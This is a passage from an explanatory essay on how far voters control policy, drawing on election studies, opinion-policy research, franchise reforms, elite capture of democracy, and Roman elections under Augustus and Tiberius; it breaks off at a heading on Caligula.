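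The best evidence for this view comes from Przeworski's study of about 3,000 elections held since 1788. He found that peaceful handovers are hard to start but soon become routine. By 2008, sixty-eight countries, including China and Russia, had never had an election that led to a peaceful handover between parties. Within a period of regular elections, the first change of government took nine elections on average, the second took 3.4 more, and the third another 2.3. Breakdowns also became rarer with each change, and none occurred after more than six changes.

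The threshold of six changes of government depends on which cases are counted. Chile's democracy fell in 1973 after five and Italy's in 1922 after six, but counting France in 1940 would raise the threshold to nine. Countries with many handovers also differ from the rest in other ways that could explain their survival. One may be income. Przeworski reported in his 1999 essay that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income per head above 6,055 dollars, Argentina's level in 1976. Many democracies also fail before they can form the habit. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that half of democratic constitutions fail within sixteen years.

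Even a perfect record of losing parties giving up office would not show that habit works without calculation. Przeworski explains the pattern as learned trust, in which a party gives up office more readily if its opponents have done so before, because it then has reason to think it can survive losing. Fearon adds that between 1989 and 1992 the share of countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost half, and that 18 of the 31 new democracies were outside eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Deep cultural habits do not change that fast, but expectations about what other people will do can, especially when a crowd in a neighbouring country has just brought down its rulers.

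Norms and calculation probably support each other. An officer who would refuse an illegal order on principle makes a president less likely to succeed in staying in power, so she may leave out of self-interest. If the force she relies on does not depend on such officers, only her own principles can make her leave. In the example, they would have to outweigh a gain of 98, the difference between 130 and 32. Some leaders' principles would, but Fearon warns that rivalry can convince almost any party that keeping the other side out is right.

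Przeworski's figures also cover changes of government and constitutional breakdowns, but not what each new government managed to do. The invented republic would count as a success in them because it had three peaceful handovers in twenty years and no coup.

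## How far do votes steer policy in working democracies?

To judge how much control voters could lose, we need to know how much their votes affect policy today in countries where elections work, such as Sweden and the United States.

### Choosing and punishing

Elections can influence policy in two ways. Voters can choose a candidate who already wants what they want, or who is unusually able, and they can threaten to remove an official who serves them badly. The economist Robert Barro (1973) and the political scientist John Ferejohn (1986) modelled the threat. In these "political agency" models, voters resemble an employer who can't watch an employee at work. Ferejohn's version assumes that all politicians are alike and self-interested, so voters gain nothing by looking for a better one and can only decide, after seeing how the incumbent has performed, whether to re-elect them.

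Suppose an official can gain 30 by diverting public money and values another term at 50. Voters detect diversion with probability d and re-elect her unless they do. She gets 50 if she stays honest and 30 + 50(1 − d) if she diverts the money, so she stays honest only if d is at least 0.6. Auditors, newspapers and an inquisitive opposition all raise d. In her last permitted term she cannot be re-elected, so in this model she diverts the money however closely voters watch. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) found a milder version of this in audits of Brazilian local governments, where mayors who could stand again misappropriated 27 per cent less than mayors who could not.

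Ferejohn showed that the threat of being voted out weakens when voters disagree. If each voter judges an official only by what they personally received, she can rely on whichever majority will accept the least, and voters end up competing to demand less. Voters control her better if they all judge her by how the country as a whole has done.

The threat of removal can also conflict with choosing the better candidate. As Fearon pointed out in a 1999 essay, voters lose nothing by punishing an incumbent if the challenger is just the same, but real candidates differ. Someone who cares a great deal about abortion may vote to keep a corrupt incumbent because the honest challenger is on the other side of the issue. David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler (2004) tested whether the threat of defeat affects how members of the United States House of Representatives vote. If it pulls members towards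 the voters, their votes in Congress should shift when their party's chances in the district rise or fall. Using very close races, which change those chances almost at random, they found hardly any shift. Voters in their data influenced policy mainly by deciding which of two candidates with fairly fixed views won the seat.

### Blaming the wrong people

The threat of being voted out works only if voters connect what happened to them with what the official did. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters do this badly. American voters judge a president's economic record mostly by the last few months before the election. They also punish the president's party for bad weather. Achen and Bartels estimate that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet. In their most famous case, Woodrow Wilson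 lost about three percentage points in New Jersey's beach counties in 1916 after a series of fatal shark attacks off the coast.

The evidence that shark attacks lose presidents votes is shaky. Andrew Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) collected data on fatal shark attacks in American waters since 1872 and found little sign that they generally had this effect. The evidence that voters have short memories is stronger, and short memories have practical consequences. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters reward presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, and estimated that a dollar of preparation prevents about 15 dollars of later damage.

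When voters blame officials for events outside their control, officials have less reason to behave well. The official in the earlier example, who can divert 30, might lose four elections in ten because of droughts and foreign recessions, even when voters have caught her at nothing. Staying honest would then be worth only 0.6 × 50 = 30 to her. Diverting the money would be worth 30 plus whatever chance of re-election remains, so she would stay honest only if voters detected every diversion. If bad luck made her lose more often than that, she would divert the money even if she were certain to be caught.

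Achen and Bartels also make the more radical claim that most people choose a party because of the groups they belong to and then adopt its opinions, so election results are weak evidence of which policies people want. On their account, elections still restrain governments, because they bring turnover in office and give politicians a reason not to violate moral standards that nearly everyone shares.

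### Whose opinions does policy follow?

Politicians may still do roughly what people want, because they read polls or fear the minority of voters who pay attention. To find out whether they do, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion with policy in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy, and checked whether the change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they called economic elites. They also recorded the positions of 43 interest groups.

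Taken alone, the support of average citizens predicted policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page included the affluent and interest groups in the same calculation, that coefficient fell to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" and get what they want only when more powerful people want it too. Several newspapers announced that the United States was an oligarchy, a claim Gilens and Page had not made.

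Gilens and Page's calculation has to separate the influence of two groups who want nearly the same things. Across the 1,779 proposals, middle-income and affluent support have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together. Gilens and Page attributed some of this to survey error and used a corrected figure of 0.78. Bashir (2015) tested whether that was low enough to separate the groups by simulating data in which he set each group's influence. When he gave the middle a coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method still estimated essentially no influence for the middle in over a fifth of his trials.

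Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When do the Rich Win?*, counted how often affluent and middle-income Americans got their way. Majorities of the two groups agreed on almost 90 per cent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a gap that chance could easily produce. The affluent had more success in getting changes passed. Congress or the president adopted 37 per cent of the changes that the affluent favoured and the middle opposed, against 26 per cent when the positions were reversed. People at the 10th income percentile did worse than either group, as proposals that only they favoured passed 19 per cent of the time.

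Gilens used a second method to see which of two income groups got its way, looking only at proposals where their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Other researchers copied it. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this method produces a statistical illusion called Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each of two groups vanishes when the groups are combined.

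For example, suppose that among proposals the rich like more than the poor do, those with 20 per cent support among the poor pass 30 per cent of the time, and those with 50 per cent support pass 40 per cent of the time. Suppose also that among proposals the rich like less, those with 50 per cent support among the poor pass 20 per cent of the time, and those with 80 per cent support pass 30 per cent of the time. In both groups, more support from the poor makes a proposal more likely to pass. But if an analysis combines equal numbers of each, proposals with 20, 50 and 80 per cent support all pass 30 per cent of the time, and the poor appear to have no influence.

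When Enns allowed for this in Gilens's data, the coefficient for people at the 10th percentile rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and the one for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. He doesn't conclude that the two groups have equal influence, because in his simulations the poor appeared influential under the corrected method even when politicians ignored them completely. This happens because their opinions move with those of the affluent, so the data can't show which group politicians listen to. Enns therefore treated the public as a single group and found that its support predicted policy about as strongly as the positions of business groups did.

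One pattern favouring the affluent remains after the reanalysis. A proposal is more likely to pass if they like it more than other people do. In Branham and colleagues' figures, when majorities of both the middle and the affluent favoured a change, it passed 44 per cent of the time if the affluent favoured it more strongly and 35 per cent if the middle did. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), suggested to Enns that this is close to what most people originally took from Gilens's work.

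Enns replied that the pattern may not benefit the affluent. For example, they were more likely than the poor to support a Medicare cut proposed in 1986, but only 17 per cent of them did. He suspects that organised interests, very rich donors or politicians themselves often want the same proposals as the affluent. If he is right, the affluent have less power than Gilens thought, but ordinary voters are no better off, since something other than their support still helps decide which proposals pass. The surveys also don't show how often billionaires get what they want, because the 90th percentile corresponded to a family income of just over 155,000 dollars in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn.

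Political scientists have repeated Gilens's analysis in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, where campaigns are cheaper and unions stronger. Across almost 2,000 proposals, support among the affluent predicted a change in policy about twice as strongly as support among middle-income people, and about four times as strongly as support among the poor. The gap was smaller under left-wing governments in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. These studies have the same problem with overlapping opinions, and Enns counts Dutch and Norwegian work among the research that used the misleading comparison. By contrast, research on taxes and benefits in rich democracies has found that policy still mostly serves the economic interests of the middle class.

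Public opinion as a whole influences policy only weakly, whichever group has more influence. Branham and colleagues found that proposals favoured by majorities of all three income groups (the poor, the middle and the affluent) passed 40 per cent of the time, while proposals opposed by majorities of all three passed 24 per cent of the time. The American system makes new laws hard to pass, which partly explains why popular proposals often fail but not why unpopular ones pass. Bashir notes that the full Gilens and Page model, which includes interest groups, accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in policy outcomes.

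All these studies compare policy with opinions rather than votes. People may come to like a policy because their leaders promote it, and pollsters seldom ask about ideas that no powerful person has raised. Even a perfect match between opinion and policy wouldn't show whether policy would have been different if people had voted differently.

### When the electorate changes

The effect of votes on policy is easier to measure where a reform changed who could vote, or whose votes counted, and little else. Brazil's switch to voting machines did this almost by accident. Its paper ballots required people to write down a candidate's name or number, and many who read poorly spoiled theirs. In 1998 the country introduced the machines, but only in municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. Thomas Fujiwara (2015) compared municipalities just above and just below that line and found that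 the machines cut the share of uncounted votes by about 12 percentage points. As a result, roughly a tenth of the electorate, mostly people with little schooling who already had the legal right to vote, began to have their votes counted.

Fujiwara then compared Brazil's 27 states, counting the federal district, by how much of their electorate had received the machines early. He estimated that the machines raised the share of state budgets spent on health care by 3.4 percentage points, which increased health spending by about a third over eight years. More mothers with little education attended prenatal check-ups, and the share of their babies born underweight fell by half a percentage point. He found no such gains for better-educated mothers, who more often used private care. The spending estimate is less certain than the one for spoiled ballots because it relies on only 27 states, but the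 benefits went to the people whose votes had started to count.

Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington (2014) studied the US Voting Rights Act of 1965, which ended the literacy tests that some southern states had used to keep Black citizens off the rolls. They compared these states with southern states that had no such tests. Once the tests were gone, state money shifted towards counties with larger Black populations. A 10 per cent rise in turnout went with roughly 10 per cent more state aid. The legislators who allocated it were still overwhelmingly white, so the shift can't have come mainly from Black voters electing Black legislators. White politicians had begun to compete for Black votes, which they had previously been able to ignore.

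Women's suffrage had even larger effects. American states gave women the vote at different dates between 1869 and 1920, and Grant Miller (2008) used the differences in timing to estimate them. Local spending on public health rose by about 35 per cent within a year or so, and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. Deaths fell only from infectious diseases that better hygiene prevents. This fits the door-to-door hygiene campaigns that the new money paid for, and makes it less likely that the states that adopted suffrage early were improving anyway.

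Politicians in that period were partly responding to how they expected women to vote. In 1921 Congress funded a national programme of care for mothers and infants, and historians usually give fear of the new women's vote as one reason. Congress let the programme lapse in 1929, after it had become clear that women did not vote as a bloc.

Adding voters doesn't always change policy. Mitchell Hoffman, Gianmarco León and María Lombardi (2017) studied Austrian states that introduced and later repealed compulsory voting. The laws raised turnout by about ten percentage points, but the researchers found no effect on how much governments spent or what they spent it on. The extra voters tended to have little interest in politics and no firm party loyalty. By contrast, poor Brazilians, Black southerners and American women had needs that governments had neglected, and politicians could see roughly what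 would win their votes.

These reforms also brought in large groups of voters at once, so they probably overstate how much an ordinary swing between parties changes policy. They mostly concern local services and public spending, and give no reason to think that votes influence foreign policy or banking rules as strongly. Still, they meet the two hardest parts of the test for meaningful control, because policy changed when the electorate did, and in the direction that the new voters had reason to want.

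Voters in working democracies therefore have real but partial control, and it is much stronger in some areas than in others. Voters in the invented republic have far less. A decline smaller than the republic's would be hard to detect by comparing opinion polls with new laws, because the two are already only loosely linked. It would be easier to see if a large group with obvious needs gained the vote, or began to use it differently, and the budget did not change.

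## How can power move while the constitution stays the same?

When American states gave women the vote, and when Brazil began counting poor people's ballots, governments shifted spending towards the new voters within a few years. The freed slaves of the American South got much less from voting. Black men there gained the vote in the late 1860s, and in 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying it because of race. Yet for decades most Black southerners worked other people's land for very little pay, often for the same families as before, under laws that made it hard to leave.

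### Outspending the voters

*Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) presents a model of how people can gain the vote and see little change. A small elite of landowners and a large group of citizens compete for power in every period. The winner decides whether employers must pay competitive wages or can hold them down, and whether the country will be a democracy in the next period. The elite's strength depends on how much it spends on lobbying, bribing politicians, taking over parties or hiring gunmen. The citizens' strength varies randomly, because it is hard to predict when so many people will manage to act together. Democracy adds a fixed amount to the citizens' strength, because they have most of the votes and parties help them organise.

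The elite can buy power because it has few members. A landowner who is one of a few hundred knows that his contribution makes a difference, while a labourer who is one of a million knows that hers does not.

An example with invented numbers shows how the elite responds to the citizens' bonus. Each unit of strength costs the elite 1, and winning is worth 80. If the two sides are equally strong, the elite wins 40 per cent of the time. A lead of 10 units raises its chance to 60 per cent, a lead of 20 to 70 per cent and a lead of 30 to 75 per cent. It never wins when it is weaker. Under a dictatorship the two sides start equally strong, and the elite buys 10 units. These cost 10 and add 20 percentage points to its chance of winning, which is worth 16. Another 10 units would also cost 10 but add only 10 points, worth 8, so the elite doesn't buy them.

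Now the country becomes a democracy, and the citizens start 20 units ahead. The elite spends 30 each period, 20 more than before, to restore its lead of 10 and its 60 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 10 is still the best one to buy because the price of strength and the value of winning haven't changed. Workers therefore have a 40 per cent chance of competitive wages under either constitution, a result Acemoglu and Robinson call "invariance".

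The offset is perfect only if the vote adds a fixed amount to the citizens' strength and money buys power at the same constant rate under both constitutions. If courts and newspapers make bribery and violence less effective in a democracy, the elite recovers only part of what it lost. In the published version, *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008), citizens can also spend money on power, and the offset is complete only under certain conditions. The more general result is that an elite that loses votes has a reason to spend more on other kinds of power.

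Strengthening the vote can make repression more likely, up to a point. In the example, 64 of the 80 that the elite gains by winning comes from cheap labour. The other 16 comes from restoring the dictatorship, which makes holding power 20 cheaper in the next period. The elite values that later saving at 0.8 of its amount. If the citizens' bonus rises from 20 to 50, the saving is worth 40 and winning is worth 104. A lead of 20 is now worth buying, so the elite wins 70 per cent of the time under either constitution. But if the bonus rises to 60, that lead costs 80 in a democracy, more than the elite can expect to gain from it. The elite then stops spending, and once the citizens have won, democracy is permanent. For some values in the full model, whether democracy becomes permanent under the same constitution depends on what the landowners expect.

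### Captured democracy

In this first version of the model, whoever wins can change both the labour laws and the constitution. Overthrowing a democracy is usually harder than influencing its laws, so Acemoglu and Robinson also study a version in which a narrow victory gives the elite the labour laws it wants, but it needs a wide victory to abolish elections. The result can be a captured democracy, in which elections continue but economic institutions favour the elite.

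Labour repression can then be more likely in a democracy than in a dictatorship. In a democracy, the elite has an additional reason to spend, because a wide victory would end elections. It therefore spends more than it needs to offset the vote, and often wins by enough to control wages but not to change the constitution. This result depends on how luck affects the citizens' strength. Under other assumptions, the elite may capture democracy only partly, so repression still occurs but is no more likely than in a dictatorship.

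On wages alone, citizens would be better off without such a democracy. To explain why they would still defend it, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that citizens value democracy for its own sake or for its other benefits. This is plausible, because people may care about free speech or fair trials as well as pay. So citizens may sincerely support a captured democracy and still have no control over the economic question that matters most to them.

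### The South after slavery

The southern landowners used most of the methods in the model. They had kept their land, although Congress had debated giving some of it to the freed slaves. The historian Jonathan Wiener found that in five Alabama counties, 18 of the 25 largest landholders in 1870 came from families in the 1860 planter elite. In 1865 Alabama passed a law against vagrancy, which made it risky to be without a job, and one against "enticing" workers away from their employers, which discouraged planters from competing for labour. The Ku Klux Klan used terror to keep Black workers on the plantations.

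After federal troops withdrew in 1877, the southern states brought in poll taxes and literacy tests that stopped most Black men and many poor white men from voting. The Democratic Party ruled with little opposition. Income per head in the South fell from about 70 per cent of the national average before the Civil War to about half afterwards, and stayed there until the 1940s.

Landowners and their allies in the South first used violence and party organisation against people who could vote, then used the power they had gained to take the vote away from most of them. The Fifteenth Amendment remained in the constitution throughout. The South was therefore never a pure case of people lacking control despite honest elections. Acemoglu and Robinson offer the case as an illustration of their model, not a test of it, and they note that economic historians disagree about how far the planters could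 act as a single employer. Historians do agree that the planters used coercion and violence to control Black labour.

This system broke down when several things changed at about the same time. Mechanical cotton pickers arrived in 1949, and by the end of the 1950s they harvested half the crop in the main cotton states. Landowners therefore gained less from cheap labour, and many Black workers were leaving the region anyway. Meanwhile, the civil rights movement, the Supreme Court and the Voting Rights Act made southern politics harder to control. In the model's terms, the elite's prize shrank and the citizens' bonus grew. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that democratic reform is more likely to last if it comes with changes that reduce the elite's gains from power or its ability to buy power. Congressman George Washington Julian made a similar point during the Civil War, when he asked what use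 it would be to abolish slavery if the "old agricultural basis of aristocratic power" remained.

### Taking subjects away from voters

Southern landowners had to keep defending their position in every election and every state legislature. An army or a court can avoid much of that work by keeping a subject out of elected governments' control. Valenzuela (1990), in *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings*, calls such subjects reserved domains. Elected officials want to decide them but do not, because someone they cannot remove threatens, openly or not, to bring back authoritarian rule. The constitution or an unwritten understanding may set the limits of a reserved domain. Valenzuela distinguishes reserved domains from tutelary power, a vague authority to supervise whatever a government does.

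General Augusto Pinochet, the dictator of Chile from 1973 to 1990, left his elected successors with little control over the military. His 1980 constitution said that the armed forces "guarantee" the institutional order, without explaining how. The military received much of its income directly from copper sales, and by law that income could not fall below its 1989 level, adjusted for inflation. Elected officials could not decide how the military spent its budget or what its academies taught, and they had almost no say over promotions. Pinochet had the right to stay on as head of the army for eight years. The incoming president, Patricio Aylwin, asked him to resign, but he refused.

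The voting rules made these arrangements hard to repeal. Each district elected two members, and a party list won both seats only if it received twice as many votes as the next list. A little over a third of the vote could therefore win half the seats. In western Santiago in 1989, the two candidates of the coalition that had opposed Pinochet won about 31 per cent each, while the two candidates of the right won 17 and 15 per cent. The coalition had not quite doubled the right's total, so it won only one seat. The other went to Jaime Guzmán, a leading author of Pinochet's constitution, who had received 17 per cent.

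Nationally, the right won 42 per cent of the elected seats in the senate with 33 per cent of the vote. Pinochet's government had arranged the appointment of nine more senators, who gave the right a majority. The right could then block any change to the constitution. Chile abolished the appointed seats and gave presidents back the power to dismiss military commanders only in 2005.

In Chile, the dictatorship had already put power over these subjects out of voters' reach before the first free election. Voters can also lose power over a subject later, without any change to the constitution, if a government gives in to a threat and its successors treat the concession as settled. Valenzuela warns that one elected government can follow another for years simply because each avoids challenging anyone powerful.

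Politicians can leave a subject to others without making it a reserved domain. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates without asking voters, but Valenzuela does not count US monetary policy as a reserved domain because he thinks that in established democracies, people entitled to make such arrangements have agreed to them. Chile's central bank has a less democratic origin, since Pinochet's government made it independent and chose its first board, although the board included some members acceptable to the opposition. But later elected governments kept the bank independent even after the military threat had faded, which suggests that voters can come to accept an imposed arrangement.

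### Controlling the choices

A government with full legal power over every subject can still avoid being voted out if it controls whom people can vote for. Schedler (2002), in *The Menu of Manipulation*, describes democratic choice as a chain with seven links and lists ways authoritarian rulers break each one.

| Link | What it requires | Ways to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Elected offices carry real power to decide | Keep the top posts or certain subjects out of reach |
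| Free supply | Citizens can form parties and stand for office | Ban, disqualify or split the opposition |
| Free demand | Voters can learn about the alternatives | Restrict free speech, or deny rivals money and media coverage |
| Inclusion | All adult citizens can vote | Exclude people by law or through obstacles in practice |
| Insulation | Voters can express their choice freely | Intimidate voters or buy their votes |
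| Integrity | Officials count votes honestly and weigh them equally | Falsify the count or bias the electoral rules |
| Irreversibility | Winners take office, use its powers and finish their terms | Supervise them from outside or remove them |

Schedler compares the chain to "multiplication by zero, rather than addition", meaning that if one link fails completely, the whole chain fails, however strong the other links are. Before Iran's presidential election of 2021, the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists, approved seven of the 592 people who had registered as candidates. Even a perfect count could show only which of those seven the voters preferred. Free speech and universal suffrage could not make up for the missing candidates, since people who wanted one of them had no way to vote for that person.

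No country keeps every link intact. Schedler acknowledges that running for office always costs money, every electoral system puts somebody at a disadvantage, and all elected offices have limited powers. He therefore applies his rule to gross violations and accepts that deciding what counts as gross is often a matter of judgement. The rule clearly disqualifies an election in which the government has banned its main rivals, but it is less helpful where rich donors make some candidates much more likely to succeed. If the links multiply, however, small defects could add up to a large one. If each of the seven links worked 90 per cent as well as it should, the whole chain would work about 48 per cent as well as it should (0.9 to the seventh power). Nobody can measure the links that precisely, but an observer who checked them one at a time might find nothing very wrong.

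Mexico held regular elections for most of the twentieth century, yet the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and its predecessors kept the presidency from 1929 to 2000. Electoral laws barred regional parties, religious parties and independent candidates, and for a few years they guaranteed the ruling party a legislative majority even if it won little more than a third of the vote. When demands for democracy grew in the early 1980s, the PRI relied more on fraud. As reforms made fraud harder, it used its access to public money and the media. Once the media opened up too, local party bosses tried intimidation and vote buying, mostly without success.

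Schedler doesn't know whether other ruling parties follow the same sequence, but it resembles what the elite does in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, where it spends more on other methods of control when the vote grows stronger. The PRI eventually ran out of methods that worked, so a ruling party can't always replace the controls it loses. But while it still has other methods, a reform that repairs one link may leave voters with little more control than before.

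### Relying on people who know more

In the cases so far, somebody set out to limit what voters could decide. Elected leaders can also lose control to their own appointees, simply because the appointees understand the work better. The German sociologist Max Weber wrote in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, that a political master faces trained officials as an amateur faces experts, whether the master is a parliament, an elected president or a king. The officials know the files, the precedents and the practical difficulties, and they can increase their advantage by keeping this knowledge secret. Weber's example was Frederick the Great, the absolute monarch of Prussia, whose orders to abolish serfdom failed because his officials treated them as an amateur's passing ideas.

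Robert Michels, a student of Weber's, found a similar problem inside political parties. In *Political Parties* (1911), he looked mainly at the German Social Democrats, because a party committed to equality seemed the least likely to develop a ruling class of its own. Its hundreds of thousands of members could not meet to decide daily business, so they elected leaders and paid officials to do it. These leaders and officials became skilled at speaking, negotiating and running an organisation. They also controlled the party's newspapers and funds, and could threaten to resign if members opposed them, knowing they would be hard to replace. Michels concluded that every large organisation becomes an oligarchy, and he called this an iron law. His conclusion is a problem for Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which parties make citizens stronger, because party leaders may use that strength for their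 own purposes.

Companies offer a clear case because their shareholders vote every year. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They judged that managers who owned hardly any shares controlled 44 per cent of these companies, which held 58 per cent of the group's wealth. In the Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, the largest shareholder owned about a third of 1 per cent of the company. Instead of attending the annual meeting, most shareholders signed a form giving their votes to a committee the managers had chosen. Managers could therefore in effect choose the directors who supervised them and pick their own successors, although the shareholders kept the legal right to vote them out.

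An employer can often control an expert without sharing the expertise. A minister who can't run a railway can still see that the trains are late, and she can hire an auditor, ask a rival expert or appoint somebody else. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that the United States Congress controls government agencies without constantly inspecting them, because it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain and acts when they do. Officials who expect this may do what Congress wants without being told.

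Shareholders have sometimes used their votes to remove a company's leaders. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr. campaigned to remove Robert Stewart, the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, after a Senate inquiry into an oil scandal exposed some of Stewart's dealings. Rockefeller and his allies held only about 15 per cent of the votes, but they persuaded enough other shareholders to win. The Senate had already done the investigating, and Rockefeller owned enough of the company to make an expensive campaign worthwhile. If bad managers cost a company 10 million dollars a year, a shareholder with 15 per cent loses 1.5 million, while one with a ten-thousandth loses 1,000, which would hardly cover the postage for writing to the other shareholders. Ordinary voters are like the small shareholder, so they need parties, newspapers or associations to bear the cost for them.

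Michels's law also has at least one well-known exception. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the union of American printers, in which two lasting parties competed for office and regularly replaced each other. The leaders knew more than most members, but the losing party also had people who could run the union competently. Printers earned good wages, so defeated officials could return to their old jobs without losing much, which gave them less reason than Michels's officials to cling to office.

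Monitoring fails when only the experts can judge their own results. The results may take decades to appear, as with nuclear waste storage, or the only people who could check the work may have trained with the officials, hope to work for them or depend on the same data. Even when everyone can see that an agency has failed, a minister can't credibly threaten to replace its staff if nobody else can do the job. To counter official secrecy, Weber proposed giving parliament the right to question officials and independent experts under oath.

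In the invented republic, the ministry defeated the promise on local policing by returning an unworkable draft law. The minister could have given the task to outside lawyers. If they had produced a workable law in a month, she would have known that her officials were obstructing her. If they had failed too, she would have had to decide whether the task was impossible or whether the lawyers, most of whom had started their careers in the ministry, shared its objections.

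## Which past states kept their procedures after power had moved?

The landowners of the American South and Mexico's ruling party each controlled elections for less than a century. In Rome, candidates still went before the people about two hundred years after the emperors had begun deciding who would win. Florence kept its republican offices under the Medici, a banking family that decided which citizens could hold them. Britain's monarchy also kept its form after losing its power, but that power passed to an elected house of parliament.

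### Rome

Instead of a king, the Roman Republic had magistrates, officials elected each year to govern the city and command its armies. The two consuls were the most senior, followed by the praetors, who mostly ran the courts. Tribunes protected the common people, or plebs, and could veto what other magistrates did. Former magistrates sat in the Senate, which had great influence over policy. Women and slaves could not vote, and the assembly that chose consuls and praetors gave the votes of the rich far more weight, so this was not a democracy in the modern sense. But candidates had to compete, and many ran up huge debts doing so.

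Augustus won the last of a series of civil wars in 30 BC and ruled until his death in AD 14. His adoptive father, Julius Caesar, had become dictator for life in 44 BC, and a group of senators murdered him within weeks. Augustus avoided that title and left the old magistracies in place. He was consul every year until 23 BC, then relied on the powers of a tribune and on his command of the provinces that held most of the army. In an account of his achievements that he left for publication, he claimed that he had no more legal power than his colleagues in each office, only more influence. That was defensible for each office on its own, but no earlier Roman had combined so many powers or kept them so long.

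Tacitus, writing about a century later in *The Annals*, describes how Augustus took power while keeping the Republic's offices. He gave the soldiers money, the people cheap grain and everyone peace, and gradually took over the work of the Senate, the magistrates and the laws. His boldest opponents had died in the wars or the purges, and the surviving nobles found that obedience brought them wealth and office. The provinces did not object either, since the Republic had sent them greedy officials and its courts took bribes. By the end of his reign, magistrates had the same titles as before, and few people were left who had seen the Republic.

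Historians disagree about how much voters still decided under Augustus. Many have assumed he picked the consuls himself, and have read the list of consuls as a guide to his policy. A. H. M. Jones (1955) argued that Augustus's influence limited the voters' freedom but that real contests continued, even for the consulship. Tacitus's account falls between these views, since he thought the emperor decided the most important elections and the tribes, the people's voting groups, still settled a few.

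That changed in AD 14, when Augustus's stepson Tiberius succeeded him. According to Tacitus, elections moved from the Campus Martius, the field where the people voted, to the Senate. The people protested only with "idle murmurs". Senators were relieved that they no longer had to beg for votes or buy them. Shotter (1966) points out in *Elections Under Tiberius* that their relief implies the people's votes had been worth buying until then. Tiberius recommended no more than four candidates, whom nobody could oppose or reject, and left the other places to the Senate.

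The details are uncertain. A. S. Kline's 2017 translation applies the change only to the election of praetors, but Tacitus's Latin refers only to "elections". Tacitus hardly dared to say how Tiberius handled the consular elections, because earlier historians and the emperor's speeches contradicted each other.

Inscriptions add another difficulty. University of Macerata's *Lex tabulae Hebanae = lex Valeria Aurelia*, a teaching handout, lists three laws on the preliminary choice of candidates for the higher offices. A law of AD 5 gave this task to ten groups of senators and knights, the rank below senators. Laws of AD 20 and 23 each added five more groups, in honour of princes who had recently died. These additions would be odd if the Senate had already taken over. The historian Ronald Syme, whom Shotter quotes, dismissed the laws as "ephemeral arrangements" and trusted Tacitus, a former consul,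 instead. An inscription of AD 37 partly supports Syme, since it describes a consul whom the Senate chose on Tiberius's recommendation.

The people went on voting, whichever body made the choice. Cassius Dio writes in *Roman History, 58.20* that Tiberius selected as many candidates as he liked and sent them to the Senate. The Senate unanimously chose those he had recommended and filled the remaining places by merit, by agreement among the candidates or by lot. The successful men then went before the people or the plebs, who elected them. This followed ancient custom, "so as to produce the semblance of a valid election", and Dio adds that it was still done in his own day. He was a senator in the early third century and twice a consul, so he must have seen the ceremony many times.

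### What Romans made of it

Some Romans could see that power had moved from the Senate to the emperor. When Tiberius told the Senate in AD 14 that he was not equal to the whole burden of government, a senator called Asinius Gallus asked which part he would like. Tiberius had no answer ready. Gallus saw that he had given offence and said he had only wanted Tiberius to admit that the state needed a single ruler. That same year, Tiberius's son told mutinous soldiers on the Danube frontier that their pay was partly a matter for the Senate. They asked bluntly whether the emperor also consulted the Senate about battles and executions.

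Tacitus reports that thoughtful people at Augustus's funeral were divided over his rule. Some held that one man's rule had been the only cure for civil war, and that he had brought law and security with little use of force. Others believed that he had wanted power from the start, and pointed to the conspirators he had executed during his peace. Ordinary people had often supported him. During a food shortage in 22 BC, a crowd threatened to burn down the Senate house with the senators inside unless they made Augustus dictator, but he refused the office.

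That crowd also shows that the people kept some de facto power. Rutledge argues in *Princeps as popularis* that emperors always depended on popular support, which Augustus had worked hard to build. An emperor who let the grain run short could expect a riot. The people could therefore still make a ruler fear them, but not through their annual votes.

Scholars usually trace the idea that Augustus hid a monarchy behind republican names to Tacitus's opening lines. There Augustus takes the exhausted state "under his command with the name princeps", a traditional word for a leading citizen. On the usual reading, the name disguised the command. Malloch (2022) argues in *The Return of the King* that *princeps* concealed nothing, because it was the accepted term for Augustus's new position. Malloch thinks Tacitus first describes a pretence in the next chapter, where Augustus poses as a mere consul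 content with a tribune's powers.

Malloch does not deny that Augustus's rule differed from how it appeared. But if he is right, Augustus disguised his power with the old offices, not the new title. Malloch also thinks Tacitus was describing something new, a supremacy that used republican offices but ignored their limits. He rejects the common view that Tacitus saw Augustus's rule as a return to the kings of early Rome.

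### Caligula gives the vote back

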